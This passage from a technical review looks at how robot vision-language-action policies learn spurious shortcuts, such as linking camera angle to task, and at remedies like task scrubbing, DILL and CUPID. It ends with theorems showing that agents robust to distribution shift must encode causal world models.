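Adding the third task stopped the confusion, even though it never showed the robot the tissue bag from the right or the snack bag from the left. However, the experiment had only ten trials for each swapped pair and no control with the same number of extra demonstrations from one camera. More data alone might explain some of the higher success, but it is less likely to explain why the shortcut score fell to zero.

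The researchers also cut objects out of images and pasted them into the other sub-dataset's scenes. This made π₀ follow instructions better, but they did not report π₀'s task success with these edited images. CAIAC also swaps objects, but only after checking which ones the robot's action affected.

### Different models trained on the same data

Whether a policy takes the shortcut depends on the model as well as the training data. Gerigk, Aspuru-Takata and colleagues (2026), in *When Listening Becomes Easier*, trained seven VLA models on two LIBERO tasks, each task shown from its own camera angle, and found large differences. SmolVLA, a small model, never went for the wrong bowl position on crossed pairs, while π₀ and π₀.₅ did so nearly every time when the angles were far apart.

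A policy's tendency to follow the camera angle instead of the instruction depended in large part on its backbone, the vision-language model inside it. Replacing SmolVLA's backbone with others generally made it more prone to this shortcut. The backbone with the best scores on general vision-language benchmarks produced a policy that had a low success rate and often took the shortcut, so those scores did not predict which backbone would work well in a policy.

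They also devised a way to predict the fault without running the robot. Inside the network, the planned action is a long list of numbers h. The researchers average this list over training images for each of the two recorded pairs, which gives two reference points. They then give the network a crossed pair x, such as task A seen from camera B, and compute the action margin:

m(x) = (‖h(x) − c_task‖ − ‖h(x) − c_cue‖) / ‖c_task − c_cue‖

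Here c_task is the reference point with the same instruction and c_cue is the one with the same camera. If h(x) lies 3 units from c_task and 1 unit from c_cue, and the two reference points are 4 units apart, the margin is 0.5. A positive margin means the planned action is closer to the action that usually goes with the camera.

Across 21 combinations of seven models and three camera distances, the ranking by action margin closely matched the ranking by how often the policy took the shortcut. Kendall's tau was 0.83, which means that, ties aside, the two rankings put about 92% of all pairs of combinations in the same order. Computing the margin requires knowing which cue to cross with the task, so researchers can use it only to test for shortcuts they already suspect.

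To find where the shortcut enters, the researchers used attention knockouts, which block one part of the network from reading another. At a chosen layer, they blocked the action part from reading the image, the instruction, the robot's own state or the rest of the planned action, and recorded how the margin changed. In the early layers, reading the image pushed the planned action toward the camera's task. In SmolVLA, reading the instruction pushed it back toward the instructed task in later layers. In the models that took the shortcut, reading the instruction corrected the action only weakly or pushed it toward the camera's task.

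A knockout is an intervention, in Pearl's sense, on a mechanism inside the network. It also avoids the usual difficulty of finding the causal graph, because the engineers who built the network know which parts feed into which.

### Task scrubbing

The remedy from Gerigk and colleagues, task scrubbing, adds a small classifier during training that tries to guess the task from the image features. The total loss is

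L = L_action + w L_task

L_action is the usual imitation loss, and L_task measures the classifier's errors. Training adjusts the classifier to reduce L_task, but a gradient-reversal layer flips the sign of the gradient that passes back into the image features, so the features change in the direction that increases L_task. Wen and colleagues' remedy for copycat driving used the same kind of adversarial training to hide the previous action.

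A new classifier trained after scrubbing could still identify the task from the image features. But those features kept shifting while the policy was training, so the instruction became a more reliable guide to the right action than the features.

These are the average results over three training runs with the most widely separated cameras, with ordinary training before the slash and scrubbing after it:

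| Model | Success, crossed pairs | Wrong task, crossed pairs | Success, recorded pairs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SmolVLA | 10% / 73% | 0% / 0% | 62% / 74% |
| MiniVLA | 0% / 26% | 100% / 0% | 50% / 44% |
| π₀ | 0% / 48% | 99% / 0% | 70% / 69% |
| π₀.₅ | 0% / 28% | 100% / 28% | 66% / 45% |

The π₀ result is the clearest because the shortcut disappeared without a loss on the recorded pairs. For π₀.₅, scrubbing worked in two of three runs, but in the third the policy still did the wrong task about 90% of the time. SmolVLA's success rate rose the most, although it had no shortcut to remove. Its image network is normally frozen, so the researchers gave the scrubbed version an extra trainable layer, which may account for part of the gain.

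A real two-armed robot was instructed to move a cup to a target on the left or right. In training, purple cups always went left with a blue towel in the background, and green cups went right without the towel. When the researchers crossed these cues with the instructions, scrubbing raised SmolVLA's success rate from 47.5% to 92.5%. It raised the success rate of a version with an older backbone from 0% to 100%. Without scrubbing, that version did the wrong task every time. Each policy had 40 crossed trials but only one training run. Counting wrong tasks distinguishes a robot that does something unwanted from one that merely fails, but none of the VLA studies here counted collisions or damage.

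Scrubbing needs a task label for every recording and a good value of w, which ranged from 0.175 to 12 depending on the model and task. The researchers chose w partly by success on crossed pairs, the same kind of test they then reported, and they acknowledge that how to choose it from ordinary data is unsolved. All their experiments used just two tasks, and a classifier that has to confuse hundreds of tasks might remove much more of what the robot needs to see.

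### When the instruction is the shortcut

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) found in *Seeing Is Not Reaching* that language often doesn't lead a policy to the right place, so making the policy rely more on language may not be enough. They tested six VLA models on LIBERO scenes, either moving the requested object or requesting a different object in the same scene. When asked for a different object, OpenVLA-OFT, SmolVLA and a third model still reached for where the scene's original task happened. π₀, π₀.₅ and a variant of π₀ usually responded to the new request, but by reaching for where the named object had stood in training.

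Yet π₀.₅ seemed to locate the moved object. The parts of the network that process the object's name directed much of their attention to its new position in the image. To find out whether this affected the arm, Zhang and colleagues cut two routes from the instruction to the action, one at a time. One route runs through the image, where the network matches the name to an object, and the other goes straight from the words to the action. In 200 trials with moved objects, the robot first closed its gripper on the right object this often:

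| Network | Moved object | Object in its usual place |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Intact | 29 of 200 | Not listed |
| Route through the image cut | 0 of 200 | Not listed |
| Direct route cut | 64 of 200 | 199 of 200 |

The same instruction therefore draws the arm to the object through the image and to the old location through the direct route. In familiar scenes these are the same place, so ordinary tests don't reveal the conflict.

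This matters for a remedy that Fang and colleagues propose. Their method computes the action with and without the instruction and exaggerates the difference:

a = a_without + ω (a_with − a_without)

Setting ω above 1 gives the instruction more weight. On their own benchmark of changed instructions, this raised π₀.₅'s success from 13.2% to 16.8%, or to 21.7% when a separately trained vision-only model supplied the prediction without the instruction. But it exaggerates both routes. When Zhang and colleagues applied it to scenes with a moved soup can, the robot reached the can in 5 of 50 trials, down from 21. It mostly closed its gripper on the butter, which was now where the can had been.

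Their own method treats the routes separately. π₀.₅ generates an action by starting from random numbers and adjusting them in small steps, and v is the direction of one such step. The method replaces it with

v + 5 v_image − v_direct

where each extra term is the difference that cutting that route makes to v. Across one group of tasks with moved objects, success rose from 16.6% to 40.8%, while success on the original tasks slipped from 96.7% to 95.2%. The method needs no new training, but every action takes more computation. It also can't help where the network fails to locate the object. For a bottle of barbecue sauce, the name drew little attention to the right object, and neither correction improved the robot's reaching.

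### Teaching a policy which changes to ignore

*Disentangling Spurious Correlations in Vision-Language-Action Models via Predicting Domain-Invariant Latent Lookahead* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) presents DILL, a method that changes the viewpoint, background, camera settings or image quality in short video segments of robots at work. It then trains two networks to summarize each segment as a list of numbers. The task network is trained to give similar summaries to two versions of the same segment, and the domain network is trained to give similar summaries to different segments with the same alteration. An additional loss discourages overlap between the two networks' summaries.

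The robot policy then learns to predict the task summary of the next few moments and bases its actions on that prediction. It also uses a summary of the current image, which another loss keeps separate from the domain summary.

On a crossed camera test like Xing and colleagues', the base model had zero success and a shortcut score of 0.73. DILL raised success to 58% and lowered the shortcut score to 0.05. A version that predicted ordinary video features, without separating task from appearance, still had zero success and a shortcut score of 0.65, so predicting the future wasn't enough. On a real robot with crossed target colors and viewpoints, success rose from 29.7% to 80.2%. A version that used the present task summary instead of a future one reached 83.3%, which suggests that separating task from appearance accounts for most of the reduction in shortcut use.

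The headline result comes from LIBERO-Plus, which changes the camera, lighting, background and sensor noise in LIBERO scenes. DILL averaged 69.1%, 11.4 percentage points above the best rival:

| Model | Original scenes | Camera | Lighting | Background | Noise | Average of the four changes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 95.3% | 10.4% | 76.8% | 93.6% | 49.9% | 57.7% |
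| Base model with DILL's altered images | 82.0% | 39.3% | 56.8% | 50.5% | 6.3% | 38.2% |
| DILL | 81.6% | 68.4% | 69.4% | 70.0% | 68.7% | 69.1% |

DILL's lead over OpenVLA-OFT comes from camera changes and noise, while OpenVLA-OFT did better on lighting, backgrounds and the original scenes. The comparison with the base model is more informative, since both models trained on the same altered images and only DILL explicitly learned what the versions of each image had in common. But those images came from earlier training on other data, so the test doesn't show how the base model would have done if the researchers had altered the LIBERO demonstrations, as Xing and colleagues did with their camera views.

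In *Artificial Foveated Perception for Mitigating Shortcut Learning in Robotic Foundation Models* (Sun, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026), annotators mask the robot and the relevant objects in a collection of videos, and a small network learns to predict these masks from an image and an instruction. While a policy is being fine-tuned, an extra loss penalizes any difference between the mask and the policy's own attention to the image. The gradient of this loss often conflicted with the gradient for learning the actions, and the algorithm then removed the conflicting part. This happened 11,152 times in one run of 20,000 steps. The finished policy runs without masks.

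The researchers tested π₀.₅ on a real arm in five tasks, such as assembling a lamp and folding cloth, with 30 trials per task and condition. With new distracting objects or an open cabinet door in view, average success rose from 27% to 53%. In the original scenes, it rose from 60% to 69%.

These tests show resistance to clutter more than to spurious correlations. Most of the distractors never appeared in training, so the policy could not have learned to link them to the right action, and the researchers did not cross scenes with instructions. The close match between attention and masks is also weak evidence, because the policy was trained to produce it. In Zhang and colleagues' experiment, cutting the direct route more than doubled the reaches to moved objects, while the action part's attention to those objects hardly changed. When Gerigk and colleagues directly penalized attention to the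 image, π₀ still did the wrong task in 68% of crossed trials.

### Removing the demonstrations that cause failures

CUPID, the data-selection method behind the book-pulling result, changes neither the images nor the network. The score that Agia and colleagues give each demonstration is

score = average over runs of R × (influence on the actions in that run)

R is 1 for a success and −1 for a failure. The influence, estimated from the network's gradients, is how much more likely those actions would become if the demonstration counted slightly more in training. Suppose that 14 of 25 runs fail, and that one demonstration, a horizontal pull against a white background, has an influence of 3 on each failed run and 1 on each successful one. Its score is (11 × 1 − 14 × 3)/25 = −1.24, which makes it a candidate for removal.

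Each score estimates the effect of an intervention on the dataset without retraining for every demonstration. In the bookshelf test, the researchers used this score to remove half the data, and the success rate rose from 44% to 84%, or 10 more successes in 25 trials. Adding a score for each demonstration's consistency eliminated nearly all of the gain because the horizontal pulls were more consistent.

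The bookshelf policy was a single-task network without language, not a VLA model. But π₀ also did better at tying a knot and tucking a bin under a shelf when the researchers fine-tuned it on data selected for such small policies. They conclude that large-scale pretraining doesn't by itself teach a policy to disregard poor demonstrations. CUPID can also work without any successful runs. In the bin task, the small policy failed every time after the researchers changed the bin's weight distribution, and CUPID used those failures to find which demonstrations to drop.

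### The case for varied data without a causal graph

None of these remedies requires writing down a causal graph of the task. Xing and colleagues argue that how data are collected matters most. They advise holding some factors fixed, varying the ones that matter and keeping those independent of one another. They note that the makers of π₀.₅ and Google's Gemini Robotics largely avoided OXE and collected their own controlled data. Assigning cameras to tasks at random breaks every link between the two, even unsuspected ones, as the coin flip did in the hospital corridor and domain randomization did in simulation.

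That is still an intervention, even if nobody calls it one. The remedies differ in what they intervene on:

| Remedy | What it sets or alters | What people have to supply |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Filming a shared task from both cameras | The camera, during real demonstrations | Which factor to vary |
| Generated views and swapped objects | Recorded images | Which changes leave the action right |
| CUPID | Which demonstrations the policy learns from | Scored test runs |
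| Separate guidance for the two routes | Connections inside the network | Knowledge of the network's structure |
| DILL | Images, as examples of what should not matter | Which changes leave the task the same |
| Task scrubbing | Nothing in the data; it penalizes features that reveal the task | Task labels |
| Attention masks | Nothing in the data; they steer attention | Labels of relevant regions |

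Task scrubbing and DILL both train a policy to be invariant to some property of the image, which is the right goal only if that property has no bearing on the action. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that a background pattern can be a false cue in one setting and relevant in another. In the hospital corridor, for example, a yellow warning sign might appear only in recordings from one wing, so it looks like a feature of that wing, but it is also a good reason to slow down. A policy trained to be invariant to differences between wings could learn to ignore the sign, while a causal graph with an arrow from the wet floor to the sign would show why the policy should use it.

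A graph would also make explicit the assumptions behind these methods. For example, redrawing a scene from another camera assumes that the camera doesn't affect which object the robot should pick up. With one camera and two bags, this is obviously true, and a graph adds almost nothing. A graph could be more useful where many factors interact, or where the shortcut isn't visual. Kim and colleagues list object layouts, wording and demonstrators' styles among the links that DILL doesn't address.

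Causal graphs are hard to build for policies that take images and language as input, because the variables must first be extracted from pixels. De Haan and colleagues' search struggled to extract separate variables even from Atari screens, and CREST began with 70 variables for a table of blocks. Each new instruction can also change which objects matter, so a single graph for the whole policy would be huge, and using separate graphs would require a way to produce each one. Hu and colleagues had a language model write the dependencies for each two-armed task, which may be the most practical compromise so far.

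None of the VLA studies here ran a method with an explicit causal graph on its crossed tests. Until someone does, collecting or generating data for the missing combinations is the better-supported way to handle a known shortcut.

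## A theorem that agents robust to change must have learned a causal model

Many of the VLA policies became more robust without anyone writing down a causal graph, which raises the question of whether a robust controller needs causal knowledge at all. Pearl's recipe for carrying a result from Los Angeles to New York shows that a causal model is enough to cope with a known change, but not that one is necessary. Richens and Everitt (2024) proved in *Robust agents learn causal world models* that any agent that copes with a broad enough range of changes must have learned a causal model of its surroundings, whatever its design or training.

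People often cite the good regulator theorem of 1970 for a similar idea. But as Richens and Everitt point out, that theorem only proves that some optimal controller responds to each state of a system in a fixed way. A controller that does the same thing in every state could meet that condition.

### The setting and the regret bound

The setting has one decision, one utility (a number that scores the outcome) and a set of environment variables, some of which may be hidden from the agent. A change in conditions is an intervention on the environment variables. It can be an ordinary do(X = x) or replace each value of a variable with another by a fixed rule, such as moving an object 10 centimeters to the left. It can also be a mixture, which picks one of several such interventions at random with set probabilities.

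The agent can't retrain, but it knows which change has occurred, which makes its task easier than coping with unknown changes. Any knowledge the easier task requires is therefore also required for the harder one.

Regret is the utility an agent loses, on average, by not following the best policy. Let π_σ be the agent's policy under the change σ, and π*_σ the best policy under that change. The agent meets the regret bound δ if

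E[U | π_σ] ≥ E[U | π*_σ] − δ

for every mixture σ. The theorem also assumes that:

- the environment variables include all common causes;
- the analyst who studies the agent knows how the utility depends on the decision and the environment;
- the decision doesn't affect any environment variable that affects the utility;
- no single policy is best under every distribution of the environment variables.

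If δ is zero, the agent's choices under all these changes determine the causal graph and the probabilities for every direct or indirect cause of the utility. The exceptions are finely balanced environments, such as one where a variable changes how much the utility varies but not its average. If δ is small, the choices determine an approximate model, in which the error in each probability grows in proportion to δ and weak arrows may be missing from the graph.

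The converse also holds. Anyone with the exact causal model can compute the best policy for any such change and any utility that depends on the modeled variables. If the probabilities in the model are slightly wrong, the regret grows in proportion to the error.

### Reading a hidden probability from a change of mind

The proof relies on finding the point at which the agent changes its choice. Suppose a robot must choose between two routes. One leads through a door and is worth 1 if the door is open and 0 if it is shut. The other is always worth 0.5. The robot can't see the door before it chooses, and an analyst who observes only its choices wants to know how often the door is open.

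A porter now forces the door open with probability q and otherwise leaves it alone, and the robot knows q. If p is the door's own chance of being open, the door route is worth q + (1 − q)p. The robot avoids the door when q is 0 and uses it when q is 1, so it must switch somewhere in between, at the point where both routes are worth the same. If it switches at q = 0.2, then

0.2 + 0.8p = 0.5, so p = (0.5 − 0.2)/0.8 = 0.375

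The robot may never have computed this number, but with any other switch point it would sometimes take the worse route. (Richens and Everitt's formula uses the weight on the door left alone, so it puts the same switch at 0.8. They estimate the switch point by trying random weights and counting how often the agent makes each choice.)

If the second route were worth 1.2, the robot would never use the door, so its choices would carry no information about the door. The last assumption in the list rules out such cases. If the door were open more than half the time, the robot would use it from the start, and the porter would have to force it shut instead.

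### From one probability to a causal graph

Suppose the building also has a ventilation fan that may blow the door shut. The analyst repeats the test with the fan forced on and then forced off:

| Fan | Robot switches to the door route at | Door's own chance of being open |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Left alone | q = 0.2 | 37.5% |
| Forced on | q = 0.4 | 16.7% |
| Forced off | q = 0.1 | 44.4% |

Forcing the fan changes the door's chances, so the causal graph has an arrow from the fan to the door. If the door controlled the fan, the two could be just as strongly correlated in a log, but all three rows of the table would show 37.5%. The table also shows how often the fan runs, provided nothing else affects both the fan and the door. It must run 25% of the time, because 0.25 × 16.7% + 0.75 × 44.4% = 37.5%.

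The general proof works backward in this way, from the direct causes of the utility to their causes and so on. It holds all other variables fixed when testing an arrow, so that an indirect influence isn't mistaken for a direct one.

If the agent is imperfect, each switch point gives a range of probabilities. If the robot's regret never exceeds 0.05, a switch at q = 0.2 means the door's chance of being open is between 31% and 44%, and halving that limit on regret halves the width of the range. The range is 8% to 25% with the fan forced on and 39% to 50% with it forced off. These ranges don't overlap, so the arrow from the fan to the door is certain. If the fan changed the door's chance of being open by only a few percentage points, the ranges would overlap and the procedure would leave the arrow out. A regret limit of 0.5 would be too loose to be informative, since a robot could meet it by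 never using the door.

Richens and Everitt tried the procedure on 1,000 randomly generated decision problems with two hidden yes-or-no variables and measured the errors in the recovered models at different levels of regret. They did not test it on a robot.

### Robots alter the environment they act in

The robot's choice of route doesn't move the door. Likewise, classifying a photograph doesn't change what is in it. But most robot actions affect the utility by changing the surroundings. In the hospital corridor, driving fast makes a slip more likely, and the utility depends on whether a slip happens. Researchers call such decisions mediated, and the original theorem excludes them.

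The exclusion matters because the theorem takes the utility of each decision in each situation as given. It shows that a robust robot must have learned how often doors are open, but not that it must have learned what happens when it pushes, grips or brakes. Most of the controllers in the earlier cases depend on that second kind of knowledge, P(Y | do(A)), to prevent accidents.

Richens and Everitt expected that the restriction only simplified the proof. Ceriscioli and Mohan (2025) then proved a version without it in *Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation*, with the example of an industrial robot that handles tools and transforms products. Their workshop paper from earlier that year, *Causal Discovery via Adaptive Agents in Multi-Agent and Sequential Decision Tasks*, works through a small case in which a decision D affects B with known probabilities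 and the question is whether B affects A. The utility is 1 if D matches A and 0 otherwise.

Setting B to 0 from outside cuts it off from the decision, so the door method works again. The analyst mixes this intervention with one that sets A to 1. The agent changes its choice when the intervention on B has a weight of 5/7, which means that A is 0 in 70% of cases when B is set to 0. The same test with B set to 1 gives 10%, so B affects A.

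The extension in the workshop version requires strong assumptions. The agent must be perfectly optimal, whereas the original theorem allows some regret. The analyst must also already know which variables the decision directly affects, what else affects them, and all the probabilities involved. For a single decision, the method therefore recovers everything except the immediate effects of the agent's own action.

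For tasks with many steps this is less of a limitation. Ceriscioli and Mohan treat the previous action as one more environment variable, governed by a fixed policy, and recover how it affects the next state. Only effects within the same time step have to be known in advance. (The causal POMDPs that Ceriscioli and Mohan later used for planning build on this formulation.)

### New goals instead of new conditions

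Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, asked what an agent must know to pursue many different goals in an environment whose rules stay the same. Here the agent's actions do change the state of the environment. The agent observes the whole state and can get from any state to any other.

A goal can consist of several sub-goals in order. The agent has to achieve every goal of up to n sub-goals with a probability of at least (1 − δ) times the best possible one. Its policy then determines the probability P that an action in one state leads to another, with an error of at most

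√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

For example, suppose a grasp succeeds 90% of the time and δ is 0.1. If the robot can handle goals with 11 sub-goals, we can estimate that success rate from its policy to within 14 percentage points. With 101 sub-goals, the error is at most 4.5 points.

The proof again uses the point at which the agent changes its choice. Suppose a robot will be asked to grasp a cup 100 times and must commit beforehand to either "at most r successes" or "more than r". As r increases past the number of successes it typically achieves, a good robot will switch from "more than r" to "at most r", and the value of r at the switch gives its success rate.

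An agent that pursues only immediate results doesn't need such a model. Richens and colleagues prove that its policy can be optimal and still reveal nothing about the probabilities. They also tested the recovery procedure in a simulated environment with 20 states and 5 actions. The trained agents failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's conditions, but the recovered model still had a low average error, which shrank as the agents mastered longer goals.

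This result covers the effects of actions, which the 2024 theorem left out, but the model it recovers contains less causal information. Suppose the fan and the door always change in the same second. A robot can pursue any goal there if it knows how likely each combination of fan and door states is after each action. It needs to know whether the fan moves the door or the door controls the fan only once someone props the door open. A robot therefore needs strictly more knowledge to cope with new conditions than with new goals.

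The 2025 proof also assumes that the agent observes everything relevant, which robots seldom do. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) addresses agents with incomplete observations.

### What an engineer can and can't conclude

None of these theorems requires the agent to represent its model explicitly. A lookup table listing the better route for every value of q would satisfy the 2024 theorem, and 0.375 would appear in it only as the value at which the better route changes. Richens and colleagues note that their own result proves that a policy encodes a model, but not that the agent uses the model to plan.

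The theorem also doesn't require the robot to use do-calculus. The interventions in the proof are changes to the robot's surroundings, and the robot can use any method that chooses well under them. A network trained under enough different conditions could choose well without having any named variables.

The theorem also doesn't imply that training will produce a causal model. Richens and Everitt warn that an agent can't learn one if its training data don't determine it, however strong the incentive. In their example, a classifier has unlimited records of features and labels, but as with speed and wetness in the hospital log, the records usually don't show which causes the other. The correct predictions after some changes depend on which is the cause, so no training method can guarantee low regret after all of these changes unless it adds correct assumptions. Unlabeled examples from the changed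 conditions can sometimes reveal the direction of causation, because a change to the labels alters the features only if the labels cause them.

This negative conclusion seems to me the most useful one for robotics, because it turns results about what we can't identify from records into limits on what we can guarantee about a policy trained on those records.

The positive conclusion is harder to apply because it requires an agent that does well under every mixture of interventions on every environment variable. One could object that this premise nearly assumes the conclusion, since such an agent already responds correctly to every intervention. Richens and Everitt reply that the agent only ever makes one choice, based on one expected utility, and that it is surprising that those choices reveal how hidden variables affect one another. That is a fair defense of the mathematics, but no robot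 in the earlier cases comes close to meeting the premise. The pen-placing policy that Zhao and colleagues tested failed when its table was 8 centimeters lower. A robot that copes with a smaller set of changes needs only part of the causal model, and the theorem doesn't specify which part.

The model also covers only the causes of the utility. If a hospital scores its delivery robot only on whether parcels arrive on time, and visitors' falls don't delay parcels, the robot can have zero regret without having learned what makes visitors fall.

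Both papers suggest extracting the model from a capable agent so that people can inspect it. This looks impractical for a robot with many variables. In Ceriscioli and Mohan's procedure, the number of switch points to find can grow as n²bⁿ for n variables with b values each, which is about 400 million for 20 yes-or-no variables. The accuracy of the extracted model also depends on how well the agent performs. If the robot's regret is unknown, a switch at q = 0.2 might reflect a mistaken belief about the door. Richens and colleagues show that in this case their procedure recovers the agent's beliefs, provided the agent acts on them consistently.

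### Whether robots need causal world models by design

A world model predicts how the surroundings will change, usually in response to an action. The term is loose, and *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) notes that even an action policy can be seen as implicitly containing a world model.

Gupta, Gong and colleagues (2024), in *The Essential Role of Causality in Foundation World Models for Embodied AI*, argue that general-purpose robots need a large pretrained world model that correctly predicts the results of actions, including actions the robot didn't take. For example, it should predict that a cup will break if the robot skips opening a drawer, whatever the cup's color. They cite Richens and Everitt in support. Their main concern is training data. Recordings with labeled actions are scarce and expensive, so developers will also want to use internet video, which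 mostly shows what occurs together. Gupta and colleagues argue that models need causal methods to make use of such data.

Broad training with interaction may supply the causal knowledge anyway. According to Richens and colleagues, this could happen because an agent that learns to do well on enough different tasks has to acquire a world model. Gupta and colleagues concede much of this, writing that a predictive model trained on the results of interventions can count as causal without any explicit causal theory, and that recordings alone may be enough in some settings. They also list weaknesses of the standard causal methods, which need predefined variables and rest on assumptions that people often can't check.

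Researchers still disagree about whether to build causal structure into the model or have the model learn it from data. The theorems don't settle this, because they apply to any agent that performs well enough, regardless of how it was built or trained. The robot experiments so far give more support to learning from data. For example, filming one shared task from both cameras stopped a policy from relying on the camera angle.

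Interaction also has a gap, because a robot's actions are experiments only on things the robot can affect. In Ding and colleagues' driving example, the robot can affect neither darkness nor traffic, so training can correct the false link between them only if the data already include busy nights or someone adds them.
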